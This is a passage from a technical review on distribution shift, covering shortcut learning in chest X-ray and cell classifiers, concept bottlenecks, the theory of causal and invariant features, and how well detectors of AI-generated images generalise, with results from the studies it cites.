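| Mass | (as above) | 0.55 → 0.63 |
| Pneumonia | – | 0.79 → 0.83 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Tuberculosis | – | 0.89 → 0.92 |
| Aortic calcification | – | 0.86 → 0.87 |
| Enlarged heart | – | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Pleural effusion | – | 0.95 → 0.94 |

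All three differences on the NIH images are statistically significant, as are those for fracture, nodule, mass and pneumonia on PadChest. For fractures, CheXNet had reached an AUROC of 0.93 at its own institution but was barely better than guessing on the NIH images. Adding 179,919 X-rays with ordinary labels from CheXpert raised CheXNet's AUROC on PadChest only to 0.58 for fractures and lowered it from 0.66 to 0.55 for nodules, though software had produced the added labels.

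The boxes helped most with small lesions that can appear almost anywhere, which a network trained only on whole-image labels would have the most trouble locating. But CheXDet also had a different architecture and used larger images than CheXNet (768 × 768 pixels against 512 × 512), and higher resolution should also help with small lesions. The two networks scored equally at the home institution, which counts somewhat against resolution as the explanation, but a shortcut could have made up for CheXNet's lower resolution there. Luo and colleagues believe that CheXDet also learned shortcuts, but to a lesser degree.

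A box also doesn't specify which features inside it the network should use. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of training the same network to ignore everything outside a marked region. In its pneumonia data, 90% of the sick patients in the training set had been X-rayed from one direction, and 90% of those in the test set had been X-rayed from the other. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.20. The best method, which penalized the network when scrambling the pixels outside the radiologists' boxes changed its internal features, gave 0.68. When the direction of the X-ray was unrelated to the disease, the same method lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60.

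The method also did not make the network base its predictions on the right part of the image, at least as far as saliency maps can show. The overlap between the most influential pixels and the boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. So expert knowledge of where the disease is improved the results under shift, but apparently not for the reason that motivated its use.

### When a new hospital changes the measurement

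A well-chosen concept doesn't help if the classifier can't recognize it in the new images. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, trained concept bottlenecks to sort white blood cells into five types by features such as the colour of the cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus). One bottleneck was 99.8% accurate on cells from the original source and 37.4% accurate on cells from a laboratory with different stains and equipment. Cytoplasm that had mostly looked blue in the training images looked pink in the new ones. The score for cytoplasm colour no longer indicated the same cell types, even though neither the concept's meaning nor the cells' biology had changed.

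With four labelled images of each cell type from the new laboratory, the team could identify the concepts that misfired and switch them off or amplify them, which raised accuracy to 55.0%. Retraining the whole network on the same number of images gave 75.7%, but its accuracy on the original cells fell to 63.0%. Readable concepts therefore allowed a partial repair that didn't reduce accuracy on the original cells. The study included no classifier without a bottleneck, so we don't know whether an ordinary network would have lost more or less accuracy.

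Adding expert knowledge about which concepts matter has had mixed results. Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked a pathologist to rank the importance of each concept for each type of cell. They trained the bottleneck so that removing an important concept changed its prediction a lot and removing an unimportant one changed it very little. On two outside datasets, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 66.3 to 70.5 and from 54.5 to 58.4, though the confidence intervals overlap. When He and colleagues applied the method to their own networks, accuracy rose in some outside tests and fell in others. In the worst case, accuracy at the new laboratory fell from 37.4% to 16.7%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five types.

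### Meaning, extra labels or lower capacity?

An expert-guided classifier may do better after a shift because its features are meaningful, because people gave it more labels, or because it has fewer features that could represent an artifact. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

A classifier trained on the same concept labels but without a bottleneck controls for the effect of the extra labels. Yang and colleagues ran a version of this control, shown in the third row of their results, by training the encoder on the concept labels and putting an ordinary linear probe on top. On the reversed X-rays, the control gained 24.4 points over the plain probe, compared with KnoBo's 28.1. On skin it gained only 7.0 points, compared with KnoBo's 19.8, but most of that difference came from the Barcelona and Vienna images. On the other four skin datasets, KnoBo's advantage over the control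 averaged 3.6 points. The control is imperfect because retraining the encoder may have damaged other useful features, and the control did clearly worse than KnoBo on the datasets with no added artifact. Still, most of the benefit on X-rays seems to have come from concept labels gathered on other data. Jabbour and colleagues' network similarly improved when it learned its features on data without the age bias.

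The bottleneck seems to matter when the model can't bypass it. Yang and colleagues also tested a model that combined the same 150 concepts with an unrestricted classifier. It scored 30.6% on the reversed X-rays, almost exactly the same as the plain linear probe, so having the meaningful features available did not stop the classifier from using the artifact.

KnoBo outperformed the linear probe even when both used the same number of features, chosen at random from the concepts for KnoBo and from the encoder's outputs for the probe. This held at every size tested, so having fewer features can't fully explain KnoBo's advantage. But KnoBo's features had been trained on medical reports, while the probe's features had no labels of their own, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage comes from the features' meaning or from the extra labels.

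Pang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of meaning by replacing the pathologist's ranking with a random one and keeping the rest of the method. The F1 scores were 70.5 and 58.4 with the real ranking, and 67.4 and 52.7 with the random one. This suggests that the pathologist's knowledge helped, but the intervals are again wide and the ranking came from one pathologist.

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) held the concept scores fixed and varied only the links between concepts and diseases. The average AUROC was 0.797 with links that a radiologist had approved, 0.763 with links learned freely from the data, and 0.683 for an ordinary network. All the images came from MIMIC-CXR, so the study did not test a new hospital. The concepts and the diagnoses were also extracted from the same written reports,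 which may have favoured the models that use concepts.

None of these studies trained a bottleneck on the same number of labels for properties that people can name but no clinician would cite, such as the patient's build or the tilt of the image. If that bottleneck did as well as KnoBo at a hospital that supplied no training images, the clinical meaning of the concepts would not explain KnoBo's advantage.

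## Meaningful, causal and stable features are different things

The best theoretical reason to expect some features to survive distribution shift is that a model which predicts something from its direct causes stays valid when other parts of the system change. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo as the first to show this formally. The argument doesn't require that anyone be able to name those causes.

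### Why causes can be the safe choice

Suppose that a target Y depends on its direct causes, called its causal parents, by a fixed rule:

Y = f(X_PA) + ε

Here X_PA stands for the parents, and ε is noise with mean zero that is independent of them. An intervention changes how some of the features arise but leaves the rule for Y alone. Let g be any other predictor, which may use all the features. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, split its mean squared error under an intervention as follows:

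E[(Y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[ε²] + 2E[ε(f − g)]

The term E[ε²] is the same under every intervention. The term 2E[ε(f − g)] can be negative, because an effect of Y carries information about ε, and g can use it to cancel some of the noise. But if one of the possible interventions cuts every link between the features and ε, this term is zero there, and g's error is at least E[ε²]. The error of f is exactly E[ε²] under every intervention. Therefore

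max E[(Y − f)²] ≤ max E[(Y − g)²]

where each maximum runs over all the interventions considered. The causal predictor is then minimax optimal, meaning that no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error.

The argument depends on several assumptions. All the parents must be among the features, because if one is missing and also influences other features, ordinary regression will generally not recover f. The rule for Y must also stay the same in the new domain. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) points out that a developer can test this across the training domains, but no training data can show whether it holds in the next one. Finally, the disturbances must be strong enough. The usual statement allows arbitrarily large changes to every feature. Christiansen and colleagues need only one intervention that cuts the links to ε or,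 for linear predictors, changes of unlimited size in every direction.

A predictor with the smallest worst-case error may still do badly in the domain a developer actually faces. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) describes a spectrum from ordinary regression, which is best if nothing changes, to the causal model, which is best if the features may change in any way. A compromise between them may suit a moderate shift, but choosing one requires a guess about how far the data will move. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor designed for one set of interventions can do worse than the causal predictor if the real interventions fall outside that set.

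Researchers are still looking for ways to set this balance from data. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) proposes a criterion that combines accuracy in two training environments with robustness to distributional changes. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) reweight a single training distribution to imitate additional environments.

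### Stable features that are not causes

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call a set of features S invariant if P(Y|X_S) is the same in every domain. The causal parents of Y form such a set as long as nothing disturbs Y directly, but other sets may also be invariant. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in populations with different skin tones. Skin tone changes how one symptom looks. If the other symptom is unaffected, it forms an invariant set with the two causes, and a predictor that uses all three may be more accurate than one that uses only the causes.

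In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) consider a person who sees the predictor and then changes some features to suit their own aims, as when a driver installs safety equipment to get cheaper insurance. They define a "stable blanket", which roughly contains the causal parents of Y together with effects of Y that nobody can tamper with, directly or indirectly. They prove that, for two common classes of aims, a predictor based on the stable blanket is at least as good as one based on the parents alone. But more stable features don't always help in the worst case, since *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a counterexample in which using the whole stable set is not minimax optimal.

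### A worked example

A hypothetical monitor detects a disease that half the patients have. It uses three yes-or-no features, which are independent of each other once we know whether the patient is ill. The first is a visible sign that a doctor would accept as a reason for the diagnosis, and it agrees with the label 80% of the time in all data. The second is a faint trace in the image that nobody can interpret, and it agrees with the label 90% of the time in all data. The third is an artifact that agrees with the label 95% of the time in the training data and a fraction q of the time in later data.

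The best rule on the training data weights each feature by its log odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)). The weights are 1.39 for the sign, 2.20 for the trace and 2.94 for the artifact. Any two of these add up to more than the remaining one, so the best rule is a majority vote. The sign and the trace are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Exactly one of them is right with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and the artifact then decides. So

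accuracy = 0.72 + 0.26q

The table compares this vote with the best rules for smaller sets of features, all learned from the same training data. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Features used | Training data (q = 0.95) | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Sign and trace | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Sign and artifact | 95.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
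| All three | 96.7 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |

At q = 0.5, the artifact is no better than chance, but the vote on all three features is still more accurate than the sign alone. The sign alone is more accurate only if q falls below about 0.31, where the artifact points to the wrong answer more than two thirds of the time. A monitor that uses only the sign has no shift gap at any value of q, but a hospital would usually be better off with the three-feature vote, despite its shift gap.

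Dropping the artifact and keeping the trace is better than using everything once q falls below about 0.69. Dropping the trace as well lowers accuracy by ten points without making the monitor more stable. The worst choice is to drop the trace because it looks meaningless and keep the artifact because it went unnoticed. The best rule for the remaining features follows the artifact whenever it disagrees with the sign, so accuracy equals q.

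Adding the sign to the trace doesn't improve accuracy, because the best rule using both always makes the same prediction as the trace alone. It does improve the ranking of patients, because a patient with both features is more likely to be ill than one with only the trace. The AUROC is 0.90 for the trace alone and about 0.95 for both.

If the disease produces all three features, none of them is a causal parent of the disease. The causal predictor would then have no features to use and would do no better than guessing, even though two of the features are perfectly stable.

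Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a similar trade-off in a linear model, Z = γY + η. The feature Z is an effect of the target Y, its strength γ varies between domains, and η is noise. If γ averages zero across domains, a predictor that ignores Z does at least as well on average as one trained on the pooled data. If the average isn't zero, they guarantee this only if γ varies enough. An unstable effect of the target can therefore be worth using if its strength doesn't vary too much.

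### From invariant learning to hand-picked causes

Early attempts to apply these ideas to images mostly used algorithms to find the stable features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), for example, looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every training domain. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested IRM and other algorithms with the DomainBed testbed and found no real advantage over ordinary training.

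Their results on Colored MNIST suggest one reason. This dataset contains coloured handwritten digits, and the relation between image and label changes from one domain to another. When the team chose each method's settings using data from the training domains, IRM was 51.8% accurate and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used data from the test domain instead, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could therefore find a much better rule, but only when its settings were chosen using test-domain data, which developers usually lack.

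Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, chose the features by hand instead. They used 16 classification tasks on tables of data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into domains. Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they compared these sets of features:

- Causal features almost certainly influence the target, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue.
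- Arguably causal features include all of these, along with features that plausibly influence the target or whose influence may run both ways.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the target.
- The full set includes everything in the table.

In the diabetes task, for example, the domains were racial groups. The study classed sex, education, past smoking and marital status as causal, and high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal. It classed obesity and diet as arguably causal, partly because people who have diabetes often change what they eat. A person can name all of these features, so the study mostly compares causal features with meaningful ones in general.

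The full set of features did best in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, both in-distribution and after the shift. Its shift gap was significantly smaller than that of the causal features in seven tasks and clearly larger in only one, predicting deaths in hospital. In that task, the model using causal features achieved its smaller gap by predicting the majority answer for everyone.

This is strong evidence against restricting a predictor to known causes of the outcome, but weaker evidence that causal features are unstable. The causal sets were often tiny: 4 of the 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for hospital deaths. In seven tasks, models trained on them did little more than predict the majority answer. The arguably causal sets give a fairer comparison because they were larger, with 17 of the 25 features for diabetes. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models trained on these sets had a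 shift gap indistinguishable from that of models trained on all features, so adding the remaining features did not make the models noticeably more fragile.

Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random sets of features for each task against the full set. A few sets beat it significantly, all in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those sets all omitted the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, and a teacher would surely call it meaningful, but leaving it out improved accuracy in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt had no explanation for this.

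Nastl and Hardt mention research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. Class size is then a meaningful cause whose effect isn't stable, which violates the assumption that the rule for Y stays fixed.

### Why effects of the target help

Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features did no better in-distribution than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly after the shift. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy after the shift in all five tasks.

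Bayes' rule suggests how both results can be true. Let C be the causes of a yes-or-no target Y and E an effect, and suppose that E depends on C only through Y. Then

log odds(Y|C, E) = log odds(Y|C) + ln[P(E|Y = 1)/P(E|Y = 0)]

The final term is the evidence from the effect, and it stays the same in a new domain if Y still produces E in the same way. This evidence can be too weak to change the prediction alone but still settle a borderline case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of people have diabetes and that high blood pressure is three times as common among them as among others. A person with high blood pressure then has a 25% chance of having diabetes, so the best guess is that they don't have it. But if their age, weight and family history already suggest a 35% chance, high blood pressure raises it to about 62%, and the best guess is that they do.

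The effect also carries information about ε, the part of Y that Y's parents do not explain. The minimax argument does not count this benefit because it allows for a domain in which the effect is no longer related to Y. In ordinary new domains, the two often remain related.

This matters more for monitors than for most of the tabular tasks. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) classify 11 of the 16 tasks as having features that cause the target, and say that effects of the target are much the smaller group of features in the other five. A monitor usually relies on effects of its target. Pneumonia changes how the lungs look, and a generator leaves traces in the images it produces. A rule that allowed only causes of the target would therefore exclude nearly every feature available to such a monitor.

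These monitors read effects of y, so they depend on P(x|y) staying stable, as in the formal version of the claim. The argument for causal features relies on a different condition, that P(y|x) stays fixed when x includes all the causes of y. The theorem behind that argument is about causes, so it doesn't support a monitor that reads effects.

### Two replies to Nastl and Hardt

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that Nastl and Hardt's study did not really test the theory. They took three tasks with especially large gaps in accuracy between the causal and full feature sets, and measured how much each feature's relation to the target had changed between domains. The relation had changed most for many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income task. It had barely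 changed for many of the other features. They conclude that either Nastl and Hardt had classified the features wrongly or there were hidden confounders (unmeasured variables that influence both the features and the target).

There may be another explanation if the plots treat each feature separately. In the theory, the target's distribution is guaranteed to be stable only given all its direct causes together. The relation between a single cause and the target can change when another cause becomes more common, even if the rule that determines the target from its causes stays the same.

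Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with the formula

y = a·x + s·bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. With s still 1 in the test data, a model using all the features did better than one using x alone. With s = −1, the causal model won. This is the pattern of the worked example, in which the sign alone wins only after the artifact has largely reversed. But the formula generates y from r as well as from x, so the experiment mainly shows the danger of an unstable feature, whatever we call it.

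Their criticism that Nastl and Hardt should have checked each feature's stability first also changes the question, because a developer who selects features by stability no longer needs to know which are causes. The reply's defense is that the theory's assumptions failed on these tables. Nastl and Hardt had already written something similar, that their findings don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind.

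Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) blame hidden confounding. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X inside every environment, but a hidden variable shifts the environments relative to each other, so Y appears to fall with X in the pooled data. Ordinary regression, IRM and two other methods designed for shifts all learned the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment recovered the right direction. Adding a feature that reflects the hidden variable, but is neither a cause nor an effect of Y, improved the predictions further. A feature that indicates where the data come from can thus help correct predictions in one setting, although it was a harmful shortcut in the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH.

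They also tested five training methods on eight of the tasks, using the feature sets Nastl and Hardt chose. The table gives average accuracy in percent after the shift.

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (favours the group with the largest error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
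| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (evens out errors across domains) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method did better with all the features than with the causal ones alone. But three of the five did slightly better with the arguably causal set than with all the features, by up to 1.2 points. These figures are averages over random settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned each method, so the small differences may not mean much. Still, the full set's advantage over the broader, arguably causal set is much smaller than its advantage over the narrow causal set.

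Reddy and colleagues use a "sign consistency" metric to explain why larger feature sets help. For cases where the feature set grows and accuracy improves, it measures how often another quantity moves in the direction that is helpful according to their theory. One such quantity is conditional informativeness, I(φ(X); Y|E), the information that the model's features φ(X) carry about the target within a given environment E. It rose in 89% of cases for XGBoost and 75% for the ordinary network. Concept shift, I(Y; E|X), fell in 89% of cases for both. So the additional features seem to help partly by making the relation between features and target more similar across domains.

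This fits the explanation but doesn't establish that hidden confounding is responsible, since any useful and stable feature could produce the same pattern. The measurements are also doubtful. In the 2025 version of the paper, the estimated concept shift, I(Y; E|X), is about 2 on seven of the eight tasks, but it cannot be larger than 1 because a yes-or-no target carries at most one bit of information.

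### Deciding which features to trust

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation for their results. If the domains are reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This holds when the reweighting depends only on the features, so that people with the same features may be more common in one domain than another but have the same chance of being a positive case in each. Using all the features is then the right policy, and the developer doesn't need to know what any of them mean. It stops being the right policy when the relation between the features and the outcome differs across domains, as it did for the X-ray markers.

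Without labels from the new domain, a developer has to judge which situation applies from knowledge of how the data arose. With a few labels it becomes possible to check. Kostin and colleagues studied this for linear regression, where a developer has plenty of training data and several candidate predictors, each based on a set of features that might be invariant. The number of labelled examples needed from the new domain to pick the best candidate reliably is of the order of

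log(number of candidates)/Δ

where Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and the next best. No method can do substantially better. If the difference is half as large, the developer needs about twice as many labels. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so a small labelled sample is most useful when a wrong choice of features would do the most damage.

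## Image forensics: when the subject matter is the shortcut

A pneumonia classifier should rely on what the image shows and ignore traces of how the hospital produced it. A detector that distinguishes generated images from photographs may need to do the opposite. If its training set consists of generated cats and photographs of dogs, it can score well by recognizing cats, but it will then call photographs of cats fake. A slight regularity among neighbouring pixels that no viewer would notice may be better evidence.

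Subject matter is then a spurious feature that anyone can name, while the pixel trace is a core feature that most people could neither see nor describe. But the trace is meaningful to a forensic engineer, who can explain how a generator leaves it and would accept it as a reason for the verdict. So this case is stronger evidence against relying on what a picture depicts than against relying on meaningful features in general.

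Researchers working on these detectors also use "semantic" to mean three different things: the subject matter of a picture, the features of a pretrained encoder (which converts each picture into a list of numbers), or visible implausibility, such as a bus flying through the air. An encoder's features may carry information about much besides the subject matter, so evidence about one of these may not apply to the others.

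### How generators leave traces

Many image generators compute a small grid of values first and then enlarge it in steps, a process called upsampling. One common method inserts zeros between the existing values and fills the gaps with a filter that the generator learned in training. If a row of values has the spectrum X, inserting a zero after each value gives a row with the spectrum

Y(ω) = X(2ω)

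The frequency ω runs from 0, for areas of constant brightness, to π, for values that alternate from one pixel to the next. Because X repeats every 2π, the strong low frequencies of the original row appear twice in Y, once near 0 and once near π. The filter should remove the copy near π, and any remnant appears in the picture as a faint checkerboard. In *Beyond Semantic Features*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found checkerboard noise in smooth areas of images generated by Midjourney, but not in camera photographs, and suggested that upsampling may be the cause.

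Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion first produce a compressed version of the picture, then use a separate network, the decoder, to turn it into pixels. The decoder can also leave a trace, even when the compressed version came from a real photograph. Cameras leave traces too. Their sensors add noise, while generated images are often too smooth, according to *A Sanity Check for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024).

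Upsampling is so common that some of its effects appear across many generators, but others depend on the filters and the decoder, so they appear in only one generator or a few similar ones. Yan and colleagues report an extreme case from GenImage, a benchmark with images from eight generators. F3Net, a detector that analyses the frequency spectrum, was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It was 99.9% accurate on images from that generator, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from Wukong, which has a similar architecture. On each of the other five generators it was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing. It probably learned a genuine trace of Stable Diffusion, but because that trace was enough to fit the training data, nothing in training favoured a trace that other generators share.

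### CNNSpot and UnivFD

Early detectors did better than this within one family of generators. For CNNSpot, published in 2020, Wang and colleagues trained a standard image network to distinguish photographs from images made by ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is a generator trained to fool a second network. With suitable blurring and compression of the training images, CNNSpot could also recognize images from other GANs.

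In 2023, Ojha, Li and Lee published UnivFD, which trains only a linear classifier on features from the frozen image encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. UnivFD is "semantic" in the sense that it uses a pretrained encoder, but nobody chose its features for their meaning.

The table gives average accuracies in percent, calculated from Yan and colleagues' results for each generator. All four detectors were trained only on ProGAN images, so diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise, were a new family of generators for them.

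| Detector | What it uses | Seven other sets of GAN images | Eight sets of diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | Features learned from the pixels | 86.2 | 53.6 |
| UnivFD | Frozen CLIP features | 90.8 | 65.0 |
| PatchCraft | Relations between pixels in rough and smooth patches | 86.5 | 90.4 |
| AIDE | CLIP features and noise patterns in patches | 92.5 | 92.1 |

The encoder gave UnivFD an advantage over CNNSpot on both families, but the accuracy of PatchCraft, which relies on low-level pixel relations, held up far better in the move to diffusion models. Yan and colleagues, who designed AIDE, suggest that UnivFD declined because diffusion models make fewer visible mistakes. If so, its encoder features partly reflected how implausible an image looked. This explanation is a conjecture, and UnivFD's accuracy on diffusion images varied widely, from 50.8% for DALL-E 2 to 85.3% for VQDM.

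Small differences between papers deserve little weight here. For UnivFD trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 73.3% on GenImage, and Zhou and colleagues report 88.8%.

### Scrambling the picture

If subject matter misleads detectors, hiding it during training should help. Zhou and colleagues did this with a method called pixel-level mapping, which replaces each brightness value v, from 0 to 255, with

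φ(v) = v − 256 · round(v/256, 2)

where the rounding is to two decimal places. The neighbouring values 4, 5, 6 and 7 become −1.12, −0.12, 0.88 and −0.68, so a smooth patch of sky becomes jagged. The mapping also repeats almost exactly every 64 levels, which means that a dark pixel and a much brighter one can receive the same number. But pixels that were equal stay equal, so much of the local pattern survives. In a random version of the method, each of the 256 levels gets a random number, with a new set of numbers for every image and colour channel.

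The team trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and tested it on all of GenImage. The fixed mapping averaged 98.4% accuracy and the random one 97.5%, compared with 67.0% for the same network without a mapping. In a second test, the team trained on ProGAN images of cars, cats, chairs and horses. The fixed mapping scored 97.9% on images from nine other GANs, compared with 77.6% for UnivFD.

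Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to the loss of "semantic bias". Their term covers both broad, smooth image content and flaws, such as blur, that differ between generators, so it mixes subject matter with visible implausibility. They checked that the mapping obscures the subject matter. A network trained to recognize objects in mapped pictures did worse than one given pictures cut into small, shuffled patches.

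That check doesn't establish why detection improved. Filtering out the low frequencies, where most of the semantic bias supposedly lies, lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 64.4%. Shuffling patches of 8 × 8 pixels raised accuracy only to 70.7%, and shuffling patches of 2 × 2 pixels reduced it to chance. The team says this is because these methods destroy useful traces or leave some of the content intact. But the mapping also exaggerates small differences between neighbouring pixels, which could make the traces easier to learn even if the content did no harm. Separating the two effects would require amplifying the traces while leaving the content readable.

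Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Falsify*, come closer to isolating the subject matter. They divide each picture into tiles, compute features for each tile with a frozen CLIP encoder, and swap some of these features between pictures during training. A fake remains a fake as long as it keeps one generated tile, so the labels stay correct, but the overall scene becomes less predictive of the label. Adding the swap to their baseline raised average accuracy on GenImage from 91.9% to 96.4%. Swapping also makes the training examples more varied, which may account for part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that encoder features can be useful for detection even when the overall scene is a poor guide.

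### What a pretrained encoder contributes

AIGI-Now, a benchmark of recent generators, allows a more direct test because it has two kinds of fakes. The pixel subset consists of real pictures rebuilt by an encoder and decoder, a process that keeps the content but changes the fine statistics of the pixels. For the semantic subset, where "semantic" means visible implausibility, GPT-4o introduces inconsistencies into the content, and heavy processing then removes superficial visual signals.

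In *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both subsets to test LHSDet, a detector that combines three kinds of information. One branch analyses texture and noise without shrinking the picture, a second applies a pretrained encoder to a reduced copy, and a third supplies a written caption. A language model then classifies the image as real or generated. The training data were 2,000 real images and 2,000 images from one generator, including both kinds of fakes. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight other generators.

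| Detector | Pixel subset | Semantic subset |
|---|---|---|
| NPR (relations between neighbouring pixels) | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| UnivFD | 87.8 | 96.9 |
| AlignGemini (separate semantic and pixel detectors) | 92.1 | 93.2 |
| LHSDet | 94.3 | 98.1 |

UnivFD scored 87.8% on the pixel subset, where the fakes keep the content of the real pictures. Subject matter should help little there, so the CLIP features must carry other information that separates real from fake. NPR did badly on both subsets, perhaps because the team resized the images, which alters the relations between neighbouring pixels.

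Yao and colleagues also removed one branch of LHSDet at a time and tested the rest on eleven sets of high-resolution images. Average accuracy was 96.4% for the full detector, 94.3% without the caption, 90.3% without the texture branch and 58.7% without the encoder. For Midjourney 6, removing the texture branch lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 71.5%. Yan and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AIDE, which was 75.3% accurate with only its encoder, 76.7% with only its patch features and 92.8% with both.

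Whether the encoder learned from language doesn't seem to matter. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, put the same kind of classifier on several frozen encoders and tested them on five unseen generators. The average AUROC was 0.881 for CLIP, which learned from captions, and 0.988 for DINOv3, which learned without captions to give similar features to different views of the same picture. I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, which also learned without captions, did much worse than CLIP, at 0.719 and 0.691. How an encoder learns therefore matters a great deal, but closeness to concepts that people can put into words doesn't explain the ranking.

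Subject matter can still help if the detector uses it as context. In *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the features of another frozen model, the Perception Encoder, to measure the shift from the average real picture to the average generated one within each of 1,000 object classes. Part of this shift was common to the classes. The rest was more similar for related classes, such as two kinds of bird, than for unrelated ones.

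Their detector, PE-SMP, therefore sorts pictures into 16 groups with similar content, and learns a real reference point rᵢ and a fake one fᵢ for each group. In simplified form, the score of a picture x is

s(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · [d(x, rᵢ) − d(x, fᵢ)]

Here d is the angle between two feature vectors, and gᵢ(x) is larger when x resembles group i. A positive score means that x is closer to the fake reference points. The image's content determines which reference points count most, so a picture of a bird is compared mainly with similar pictures, and the fact that it shows a bird is not itself evidence that it is real or fake. In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a feature that identified the data's source helped in much the same way, by correcting a prediction based on other features.

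### When the dataset gives the answer away

Pixel-based detectors that ignore subject matter can still learn shortcuts, because compression and resizing also leave patterns in the pixels. If the photographs in a training set are JPEG files and the generated images are not, a detector can learn to recognize JPEG compression. It can also learn to rely on differences in image size. GenImage takes its photographs from ImageNet, where sizes vary, while its generated images have fixed sizes, such as 256 × 256 pixels for some generators and 1024 × 1024 for Midjourney. Zhou and colleagues trained on small random crops to avoid cues from resizing.

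Content can differ between real and fake images even when a team tries to match it. Yan and colleagues used the same search terms to collect real and generated images for Chameleon, a test set of realistic fakes. But the set has 5,865 generated images of people and 3,713 photographs of them, while for animals it has 313 generated images and 3,998 photographs. A rule that calls every picture of people fake and everything else real would be right for 17,015 of the 26,033 images, or 65.4%. The best of the ten detectors they tested scored 65.8%. A detector that had learned to associate people with fakes could do fairly well on Chameleon without recognizing any trace of generation.

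One remedy is to align the training data so that real and fake images have the same content and went through the same processing. Two detectors from 2025, B-Free and DDA, take this approach. B-Free uses Stable Diffusion to make its fakes from real photographs.

*Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared B-Free with other detectors on six benchmarks. B-Free was trained on a single generator and averaged 85.0% accuracy, while the other single-generator detectors averaged between 56.4% and 73.7%. A detector trained on 5 million images and about 4,700 generators averaged 86.9%, only slightly more than B-Free. SAFE, which relies on low-level traces, was more than 95% accurate on three of the benchmarks but between 44.7% and 59.2% on the other three. B-Free was at least 78.2% accurate on all six. These detectors differ in design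 as well as training data, so alignment may not explain all of B-Free's advantage.

### New generators and pictures in circulation

Results on the Chameleon test set were an early sign that detectors' high benchmark scores might not last. Each of its fakes had fooled two human annotators. In tests by Yan and colleagues, CNNSpot and UnivFD, trained on ProGAN images, detected 0.1% and 3.2% of the fakes respectively. Many of the detectors had an overall accuracy of about 57%, which is what a detector would get by calling every image real. When trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images instead, UnivFD detected 75.0% of the fakes but also flagged 58.9% of the photographs as fake.

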